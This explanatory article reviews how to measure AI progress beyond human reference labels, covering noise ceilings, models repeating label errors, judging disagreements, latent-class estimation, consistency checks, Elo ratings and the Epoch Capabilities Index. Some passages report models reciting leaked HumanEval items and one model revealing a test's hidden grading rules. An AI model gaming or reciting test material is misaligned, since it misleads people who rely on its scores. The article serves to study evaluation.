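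The third probe uses words with two spellings. VoxPopuli's transcripts have "Mr" and LibriSpeech's have "Mister", although they sound the same. To score well, a model has to use each collection's own spelling. A model that always writes "Mr" scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 50%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%. Eight did so for pairs such as "any one" and "anyone", which both occur within LibriSpeech.

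The spelling results show that the models can detect where a recording comes from, but this doesn't make their transcripts wrong. An old-fashioned sentence may be a good reason to write "any one". The repeated errors are much stronger evidence that some gains aren't real, because in those cases the model's transcript contradicts the recording.

### Must a WER below 3% include repeated errors?

Lebryk and colleagues conclude that any model with a WER below 3% on VoxPopuli must be reproducing reference errors. The ceiling formula supports this. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, the noise ceiling is 97%, or a WER of 3%, so a system with a WER of 2% must have repeated at least a third of the errors.

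The limit is approximate. If the reference leaves out "Thank you", an accurate system is marked as making two insertion errors, although no word in the reference is wrong. The panel also missed any error that one of its members repeated, and some of its flags were mistaken. Artificial Analysis' corrections lowered the average WER on VoxPopuli by a similar amount, which suggests 3% is about right. A model that scores below the limit has not necessarily learned the errors from VoxPopuli, since it may have made some of them independently.

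All 11 models have a word error rate (WER) well above 3%, but repeating errors in the reference transcripts could still affect their ranking. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, a model that repeats 22% of those errors scores a WER about half a point lower than if it repeated 5%. The gap between the worst of the six leading models and the best of the others may be as small as 0.7 points. On errors marked by human annotators, the leading models repeated 38–52% and the others 7–19%. If those errors affected 3% of the words, repeating them would give the leading models an average advantage of about 0.9 points, enough to account for a 0.7-point gap.

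People had also marked 93% of the errors that the panel flagged, so relying on models to find them is not a serious weakness. It is less clear why the leading models repeat these errors. Developers may have trained on the test transcripts, kept whichever version of a model scored best, or used VoxPopuli's own training recordings, which were transcribed with the same habits. About 40% of the test speakers also appear in a widely used version of those training recordings, but the leading models did not repeat errors more often for these speakers (22%) than for the rest (26%).

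Hume AI has an interest in showing that public leaderboards mislead buyers. It also has its own benchmark, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which presents the same three probes. But the researchers have published their code, so other groups can repeat the tests.

### Language models that recite the test

Researchers can also look for answers that a language model could not have worked out from the question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four models keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with the next programming problems in HumanEval, in order and with their reference solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". Across many runs, it wrote out 96% of the HumanEval problems word for word.

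ERNIE had the highest average of the four models over 20 tests, at 85.2%. When the paper counted every recited item as wrong, ERNIE's average fell to 68.6%, the lowest of the four. Neither figure is an estimate of the model's ability, because it could surely have solved some of the recited problems, but perhaps not all, without having seen them. Fresh questions are needed to find out where between the two figures its ability lies.

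A test's hidden grading rules can leak as well. One task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro output the exact limits used in the hidden checks. While it was working normally on 63 tasks, its responses mentioned apparent hidden rules in nine, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may have been good guesses, but the increase in mentions is a reason to distrust an increase in scores between the two versions.

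### A rule for reading gains

The ceiling formula also limits how much of a gain repeated errors can explain. If a system's accuracy on correctly labelled items changes by Δa and its rate of repeating reference errors by Δm, then:

change in measured accuracy = (1 − e)·Δa + e·Δm

Since Δm can't exceed 100%, repeated errors can add at most *e* to the score. If 5% of the reference labels are wrong, at least five points of a ten-point gain must come from correctly labelled items, but a one-point gain could come entirely from repeated errors.

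How close the score is to the noise ceiling also matters. If 5% of the reference labels are wrong and a system repeats none of those errors, they account for a sixth of its apparent mistakes at a score of 70%, half at 90%, and all of them at 95%. A score is therefore near the ceiling once the measured error rate is less than twice the share of reference errors. On VoxPopuli, that means a WER below 6%, and all six of the models that repeated the most reference errors were in that range.

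| Score, with 5% reference errors | How to read a gain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90% | Probably real if it is larger than chance would explain, and partly real for certain if it exceeds five points | Fresh data |
| 90–95% | May be real, or may come from repeated errors | Fresh data and a corrected reference |
| Above 95% | Not evidence of improvement by itself, because the system must be repeating errors | A corrected reference |

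The rule assumes that the test has not leaked, since memorised answers can raise a score at any level, including on correctly labelled items. It also depends on a good estimate of the share of reference errors. If that share could be anywhere from 4% to 7%, any score between 86% and 96% may be near the ceiling.

A gain at or above the ceiling can still be partly real, as EVA-02's lead over EffNet-L2 on ImageNet was. Two systems that tie near the top also may not be equally good. *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older test of materials science, but were 18.7 points apart on FrontierMat's harder problems.

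## How can progress beyond the reference be measured?

Correcting a reference lets a test measure higher performance, but the reference is still only as accurate as the people or instruments that produced it. To measure progress beyond that level, researchers have to test the system against something else, such as an opponent or a later event.

### Judging only the disagreements

Suppose a system and an expert answer the same 1,000 questions and differ on 40. Judges compare the two answers to each disputed question without knowing which is the system's. They side with the system on 28 and with the expert on 7, and cannot decide on 5. The system leads by 21 questions, or 2.1 percentage points.

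The other 960 questions didn't need checking. The system and the expert gave the same answer to each, so both were right or both were wrong, and the difference between their scores is unaffected. A *sign test* checks whether chance could explain the system's lead. If the two were equally good, each decided dispute would be like a coin toss, and 35 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 28 to 7 only about once in 2,000 tries. If all five undecided questions went to the expert, the system would still be 1.6 points ahead.

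This method measures the lead but not either side's accuracy. The system and the expert may share 50 mistakes among the 960 questions, or none. Medical researchers have often overlooked this when comparing a new test with an imperfect old one. They retested only the patients on whom the two tests differed and counted every agreement as correct, which hides shared mistakes. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says experts typically advise against this practice because it biases estimates of accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also discusses the problems with this practice.

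*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined cases where language models disagreed with the human annotators of a collection of arguments. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 disagreements with o3-mini and in 13 of 31 with GPT-4o. Because both sides were wrong in a few cases, the annotators were right in at most 25 of the disagreements with o3-mini and 18 of those with GPT-4o. By this measure, o3-mini was probably worse than the annotators, but the 18 to 13 split for GPT-4o is too close to show which was better.

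The judges must be able to recognise the better answer. Suppose the system is right on 30 of the 40 disputed questions and the expert on the other 10. Judges who choose correctly only 60% of the time would, on average, favour the system on 22 questions and the expert on 18, which shrinks a two-point lead to 0.4 points. Judges who share the expert's blind spots could reverse the result, because they would reject the system's answers on the questions that it gets right and people get wrong.

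Judges who get help from an AI model similar to the system being tested may wrongly rate the system above a human expert. Suppose the system and the expert disagree on 40 questions and each is right on 20. If the judges follow a model that repeats half of the system's 20 mistakes, they will favor the system 30 to 10. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 450 tries. ReImageNet's annotators saw models' predictions while they worked, so they faced the same risk.

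AI judges seem to share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. Ten such judges provide about as much information for estimating an average error rate as 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A sign test should therefore count each disputed question once, however many judges voted on it. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference only when they counted every vote as separate evidence.

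Wrong reference labels could explain some of the 0.56. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the three judges made their own mistakes independently, all three would usually disagree with the wrong labels, and the measured correlation would also be about 0.56. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few bad labels made little difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Wrong labels could also inflate its measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are marked wrong.

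A stronger judge may not settle a dispute if the question is ambiguous. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade 40 proofs on which cheaper AI judges and people had disagreed, without showing it the earlier grades. GPT-5.5 agreed with the cheaper judges in about 45% of cases. Some disputes were about whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it, which depends on the rules of the competition. Such cases belong with the five undecided questions.

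Laboratory tests can also miss the same things. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a new test for respiratory infections disagreed with an established one on 86 results. A third test agreed with the new one on 55 and with the established one on 31. The researchers did not treat this as proof that the new test was better, partly because the third test also detects genetic material and has limits of its own.

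### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

When several people or programs answer the same questions, their pattern of agreement can reveal how accurate each one is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose three readers answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, and each reader is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. Let *d* be twice a reader's accuracy minus one, so that a perfect reader has d = 1 and a guesser has d = 0. Let *c* be twice the agreement between two readers minus one. Then c is the product of the two readers' values of d, and for the first reader:

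d₁² = (c₁₂ × c₁₃) / c₂₃

For example, if readers 1 and 2 agree on 86% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%, the values of c are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The formula gives d₁ = 0.9, so the first reader is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% and 80% for the other two. If the first reader is an AI system and the other two are people, this shows, without an answer key, that the AI is more accurate than both.

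Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method to estimate how often each observer gives each answer when a particular answer is true. They had patient records in mind, but the method works for questions with any number of possible answers. The calculation alternates between two steps, according to Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that applies the method. The first step uses the current estimates of the observers' errors to work out how likely each answer is to be true for each question. The second uses those probabilities to update the error estimates, so an observer who often contradicts reliable colleagues gradually counts for less.

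Researchers with only two tests can give both to two groups of people instead of adding a third test. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that this works if the disease is more common in one group than in the other. Each person gets one of four combinations of results. The shares of people with each combination must add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers. The six numbers from two groups are enough to estimate six unknowns: each test's rates of missed cases and false alarms, and the share of ill people in each group. The method also requires that each test have the same error rates in both groups, and that the two tests' mistakes be independent among people with the same true condition.

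Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively. These figures are close to the estimates, but they don't check the estimated false alarms. The assumption of independence is also doubtful here, since both are skin tests. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for unrelated methods, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

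Shared errors can distort such estimates. Suppose a person and two AI systems are each right 90% of the time. The person's mistakes are independent of the systems' mistakes, but the two systems are wrong together on 5% of the questions instead of the 1% expected by chance. The systems agree with each other on 90% of the questions and with the person on 82%. The three-reader formula gives an estimated accuracy of 94.7% for each system and only 85.8% for the person. The systems appear almost nine points better than the person, though all three are equally accurate, because the formula counts the systems' shared mistakes as evidence that both are right.

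Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found the same kind of distortion in simulations with five medical tests. Four were antibody tests that tended to miss the same patients, and the fifth was an independent laboratory culture. When the analysis wrongly assumed that all errors were independent, it underestimated how often the culture correctly gave healthy people a negative result. Its 95% intervals for that rate contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations, compared with 96.9% when the analysis allowed for shared errors. When the culture was treated as a perfect reference, the intervals never contained the true value. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether they exist.

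Xu and colleagues try to prove that a system beats the average annotator by checking whether a lower limit on the system's accuracy exceeds an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy. If annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement. Annotators who agree 81% of the time on average would therefore have an average accuracy of at most 90%. The lower limit for the system is its agreement with the annotators' combined label, provided the system doesn't favour the label's mistakes over the right answers.

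They applied this to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The proven upper limit on the average annotator's score is 90.4%. This calculation includes each annotator's perfect agreement with himself, and leaving that out gives an approximate limit of 87.9%. The language model SemBERT scored 91.9%. Xu and colleagues report more than 99.9% confidence that it beat the average annotator, but they used the approximate limit. With the proven limit, the same formulas give only about 70%.

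Both figures also assume that SemBERT meets the condition, which is doubtful because SemBERT learned from SNLI's own labels and could have picked up the annotators' mistakes. Xu and colleagues confirmed that the condition held in experiments where people and programs found the most common colour or shape in a picture. But those programs had trained on computer-generated pictures with known contents, so they had less opportunity to learn human mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trustworthy answers to check the assumptions.

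### Looking for contradictions

Contradictions between a system's answers to related questions can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested AI systems for such contradictions in chess, forecasting and law.

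In chess, researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the rating. But in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.5, so at least one of them was wrong by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning but lowered this to zero after the move it recommended, which gave White an opportunity for checkmate.

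Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The checks can therefore detect improvement in a program that is already better than people. However, Fluri and colleagues found that consistency also differs between programs with different designs and doesn't necessarily match playing strength.

For forecasting, they tested two OpenAI models from that time. The table shows how often the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

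| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years move in the only possible direction, as with sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chances of two events fit their chances given each other (Bayes' rule) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

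When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, it broke the first rule only 2.9% of the time, but it became slightly worse at handling reworded questions. A system can therefore do better on one check without becoming more consistent overall.

In law, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. They also tested a model that predicts human rights violations. Where it had predicted no violation, they reworded the fact it relied on most, and the prediction reversed half of the time.

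Passing such checks doesn't show that a system is right. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) uses 50 checks to score the consistency of models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers. The 21 models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A program that ignored the question and gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4, although it was right only 39.8% of the time. Feng therefore recommends reporting consistency and accuracy together. He also mentions earlier work in which more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Consistency is therefore a useful clue to accuracy, but developers who trained for it directly could raise it without improving accuracy.

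### Contests without a top score

A rating system turns the results of games into a measure of strength. In the Elo system, the usual way to rate chess players, the expected score of a player who is rated D points above an opponent is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 rating points corresponds to an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. The scale has no maximum, so if each new version of a program scores 76% against the last, the rating rises by 200 points every time, even long after the program has surpassed the best human players.

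If there are no draws, detecting a lead of ten rating points at twice its standard error takes about 4,800 games, whether the players are beginners or far beyond human level. Programs can easily play that many. But very strong chess programs may draw almost every game, which leaves the better one few chances to win. To reduce draws, organisers can start games from unbalanced positions and let each program play both sides.

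A rating measures a program's strength only relative to the opponents it has played. If a group of programs never plays anyone outside it, its ratings can't be compared with those of another group. A single number also can't describe a case where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A high rating can hide serious weaknesses. As Fluri and colleagues point out, researchers have beaten strong Go programs with simple strategies designed specifically against them.

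Contests work best when the task itself determines the result, as in board games, computer security exercises where one side attacks and the other defends, or competitions to write the fastest correct program. Ratings based on people's votes, for example on which of two translations is better, are much less informative beyond human level. The scale still has no maximum, but two systems get the same rating if voters can't tell them apart. If voters choose the worse answer 20% of the time, even a perfect system can win only 80% of its votes, which gives it a lead of about 240 rating points over any single opponent.

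### Answers that can be checked directly

For some tasks, researchers can check an answer directly instead of asking an expert. They can wait to see whether a predicted event happens, run an experiment or have a program verify a mathematical proof.

Researchers can grade forecasts against later events, often with the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability of 70%, even a forecaster who knows that probability will score 0.21 on average. Researchers can still compare two forecasters on the same questions without knowing the best possible average score.

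Confirming a small lead takes many events. If every event has a 70% chance of happening and one forecaster always says 70% while the other says 60%, their expected scores differ by only 0.01. This difference reaches twice its standard error after about 340 independent events. The forecasters must also commit to their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

Decisions based on a forecast can hide or change the outcome. Fluri and colleagues note that if a suspect stays in jail, nobody can check a prediction that the suspect would commit another crime if released. Studies of old mammograms have a similar problem, which a randomised trial such as MASAI can reduce.

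Physical experiments can measure some kinds of progress beyond the reference. If a system proposes a new material, a laboratory can make it and measure its strength, and the result doesn't depend on whether any expert thought the idea would work. But experimental uncertainty limits how small an improvement researchers can detect. Averaging nine measurements reduces the random error to a third of that of a single measurement, but it doesn't reduce an error shared by all nine, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument. Checking a predicted protein structure against an experimental density map has similar limits.

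**Formal proofs.** A proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from stated assumptions and earlier results. This avoids the dispute over whether a proof may cite a classical theorem, because the theorem must already have a verified proof or be stated as an assumption. The program can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a system can correctly prove a slightly easier statement without solving the original problem.

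Checking answers directly removes the need for a human answer key, but a fixed set of problems can still become saturated. Tasks without a fixed top score, such as finding a shorter delivery route or writing a faster program, leave more room to measure improvement. The check also has to accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one, which SWE-bench's checks did not always do.

### Which method suits which task

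| Method | What it needs | What it can show | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging disagreements | Blind judges who can recognise the better answer and don't share either side's mistakes | Which side is more accurate, and by how much | Images, transcripts and diagnoses where experts can settle disputes with more time or evidence |
| Estimating accuracy from agreement | Several readers, or two tests and two groups, with independent errors or a good model of shared ones | Each reader's or test's estimated accuracy | Medical tests and labels from very different sources |
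| Consistency checks | Questions whose right answers must fit together | That some answers are wrong | Forecasts, probabilities and legal decisions |
| Contests | Rules that decide the winner, and varied opponents | Relative strength, with no maximum rating | Games, security exercises and other direct competition |
| Direct checks | An outcome, measurement or proof that captures the task | Whether a result is correct, or how close it is | Forecasting, laboratory science, mathematics and some programming |

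Researchers can combine these methods. For a system that reads scans, they might have experts judge the disagreements now and use patients' later diagnoses to check the experts' decisions. Fewer methods work for literary translation, because no later event or formal rule shows which version is better. If a system's translations improved in ways that even the best readers couldn't recognise, none of these methods would reveal the improvement.

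## Does a flat curve show that AI stopped improving after passing people?

Researchers use past cases to estimate how long AI systems take to go from beginner to expert level, and how far they go beyond it. If systems usually slow down once they pass people, a program that matches experts today may stay near their level for years. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* discusses the opposite argument, that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about human level. But it would be no coincidence if test scores stopped there, because people usually supply the answers.

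AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists the research group's case studies of this kind. Most are about games, such as chess and Go, where ratings have no maximum and can keep rising after programs pass people. In image recognition and medical diagnosis, however, scores can level off because the reference answers contain errors.

### ImageNet

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses top-5 error, as the ImageNet contest did. To measure untrained human performance, AI Impacts had five people try the task on Karpathy's web page. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. They were not a random sample, and each stopped when they ran out of patience. For trained human performance, AI Impacts uses Karpathy's error rate of 5.1%.

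| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts to untrained person | 1998 or earlier | 2012 | More than 14 years |
| Untrained to trained person | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Beyond the trained person | 2015 | 2020 or later | More than 5 years |

The 14 years begin with LeNet, an image classifier 11 years older than ImageNet. On ImageNet, progress through the human range was much faster. The best system in the 2010 contest had an error rate of 28.2%, slightly worse than the weakest of the five people. AlexNet beat their median in 2012 with 15.3%, and ResNet passed the trained human level in 2015 with about 4.5%.

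The "more than 5 years" reflects only the date of AI Impacts' study, which was published in 2020. Scores were still rising then, though more slowly than before. They had to slow down in percentage points, because only 4.5 points of error were left after 2015. The error had fallen by 12.9 points in two years and by another 10.8 in the next three.

The error also began to fall by a smaller proportion each year. The contest winners' error fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, so it halved about every 17 months before 2015 and every three years afterwards. Wrong labels could explain this slowdown. If 1.8% of the photographs have labels that no good system would include among its five guesses, the error on the remaining photographs halved about once a year in both periods. If the share is only 1%, much of the slowdown remains. The relabelling studies described earlier concentrated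 on single guesses, so they don't show how large this share is.

### Diabetic retinopathy

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) gives a similar history for programs that look for this eye disease in photographs. The reference diagnosis usually pools the opinions of several experts, so an individual expert's score measures agreement with that pooled opinion.

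| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Program from 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Program from 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Program from 2016 | 94% | 72% |
| Google's program, late 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |

Johnson concludes that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, although the dates are twenty years apart. At the setting in the table, Google's program had much higher sensitivity than the average ophthalmologist but slightly lower specificity.

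The figures don't form a reliable curve, because the studies used different photographs and references. Retinal Physician warns against comparing results across such studies and describes a test of seven programs on the same 311,604 images from US veterans. The programs' sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. These lower figures don't mean programs have become worse since 2016, because the patients and the reference had changed too.

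Johnson's history ends when programs reached expert level, so it doesn't cover a later period in which progress could look flat. Krause and colleagues' work on the same disease suggests how a flat curve could arise, because most of the gain from their last round of changes didn't show up when measured against the specialists' majority vote.

### Why a curve flattens

In an online discussion about the pace of AI progress, one participant thought that ImageNet scores had reached a cap at about human level or slightly below, and wondered whether people had got bored with the test. Another, citing Beyer and colleagues, replied that the best models were more accurate than the labels. Together they raised three possible explanations for the flat scores: progress had slowed, researchers had lost interest, or the labels could no longer measure improvement.

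The reply was only partly right. Two classifiers did narrowly beat the original labels in Beyer and colleagues' comparison, but the participant was wrong to claim that progress had been much larger than the raw scores indicated. Relabelling cut the stronger models' gains by about half, so the old labels had not masked a large improvement in these classifiers.

Researchers can test whether errors in the reference explain a flat curve by scoring old and new systems against a more accurate reference. If the newer systems then pull further ahead, as Krause and colleagues' final model did, the old reference understated progress. If the curve stays flat, progress has probably slowed, unless the new reference has the same flaws. Reference errors are also unlikely to be the main cause if scores level off far below the noise ceiling.

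One can check whether researchers lost interest in a test by counting the groups that still compete on it and measuring how much computing power they use. The ImageNet organisers retired their classification contest after 2017, so some loss of interest is likely. Running the newest general models on the old test is less informative. GPT-5.4, for example, scores far below EVA-02 on the original ImageNet labels, partly because nobody tuned it to those labels. A fairer check would be to train a modern system for the test with as much effort as developers put into the earlier record holders.

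### How the choice of scale changes the apparent speed

Even with a perfect reference, the same progress can look slow or fast depending on the scale. The *odds* of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so an accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose a system starts at 50% accuracy and triples its odds every year. The last column shows its measured odds if 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the system never repeats those errors.

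| Year | True accuracy | Points gained | True error divided by | True odds multiplied by | Measured odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 90% | 15 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 2.8 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3 | 1.4 |

Progress seems to slow sharply when measured in percentage points, speed up when measured in error ratios, and stay constant when measured in odds. Switching from percentages to odds removes the slowdown caused by the 100% limit, but not the slowdown caused by wrong reference answers.

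Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* discusses the argument that AI progress will flatten because all exponentials eventually become *sigmoids*, S-shaped curves that level off. No real process can grow forever, but a percentage score traces an S-shape even if the underlying ability keeps rising steadily. A flattening score is therefore weak evidence that ability is levelling off.

Some measures have no upper limit, but they still require a choice of scale. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system can complete by how long they take people, and calls this the system's *time horizon*. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon because this makes progress roughly linear. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the time horizon itself grows exponentially, so the same data can be described as either "steady" or "accelerating".

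### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To track progress after individual tests saturate, Epoch AI combines many tests (41, according to its *Overview*) into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few systems take all of them, but the scores of systems that take the same two tests show how hard each test is compared with the other. If a system scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, the new test is probably harder. Epoch AI can then place systems that took only one of the tests on the same scale.

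Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 179 models, 38 tests and 1,324 scores. It adapts *item response theory*, which educational researchers use to compare students who sat different exams. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The letter e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the share of reference errors. A system whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

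Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a system needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. A given ECI gain therefore multiplies the odds of success by a different factor on each test. For ten points, the factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML.

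The data don't prove that this is the right scale. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. Under the straight line, a rise from 90% to 99% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 59%, whereas under the S-shaped curve the first gain is more than six times as large as the second.

### What wrong answers do to the index

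The formula's curve for every test rises to 100%, as if a capable enough system could always get full marks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a test's answer key can keep scores below 100%, but they left this out to keep the formula simple, and the current version still has no separate ceiling for each test.

Suppose a test has ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, 5% of the answers in its key are wrong, and the systems never give those wrong answers. A system that is truly right 96% of the time has a capability of 160.5, and one that is truly right 99% of the time has a capability of 167.3. But they score 91.2% and 94.1%, which the formula converts to 156.5 and 158.5, so a true gain of nearly seven points is measured as a gain of about two.

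Tests with many errors could cause a bigger problem. The noise ceiling on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 may have been as low as 62%. On a test with that ceiling and ARC-AGI's slope, a system that solved every sound problem would get a capability estimate only about two points above the test's difficulty. Scores near 100% have little influence on the index because they barely distinguish between strong systems, but a score of 62% has much more because it looks like an informative result on a half-solved test.

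These examples use one test with a known slope and difficulty. In practice, the computer estimates both from the scores and may assign a faulty test a very high difficulty or a shallow slope. With a shallow slope, the test counts for less, so it lowers the best systems' ratings less. But each extra point on it then implies a larger gain in capability, so a system that repeats some of the wrong answers in the answer key could look much better than it is.

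Epoch AI could give each test its own upper limit, but would need audits to set these limits, because scores alone don't show whether a test is faulty or just contains some extremely hard questions. It could also leave faulty tests out. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported reviews of eight tests, rating one "Verified" and three "Flawed". The other four lacked enough published information for a verdict.

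The index can also be too high if developers tune their systems to particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared tests on which leading developers had published results with tests on which they had not. Estimated capability was about a fifth of a year's progress higher on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison would not detect wrong answers that systems repeat equally often in both groups.

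### Where the index stands

The index shows no sign of levelling off. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Another Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Errors in the tests' answer keys have not stopped the index from rising, probably in part because Epoch AI keeps adding harder tests.

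Small changes in the trend are hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test a method for detecting sudden accelerations, and the method detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. By 23 October 2026, Fable 5.1's overall ECI had risen to 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. An old model's score can change because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive.

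Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that a new statistical method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The interval assumes that the S-shaped curve is correct, so it doesn't cover the possible effect of errors in the tests' answer keys.

The index also doesn't show how far AI has gone beyond people, because Epoch AI places only models and tests on the scale. A high ECI doesn't guarantee expert work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included the two models then at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.
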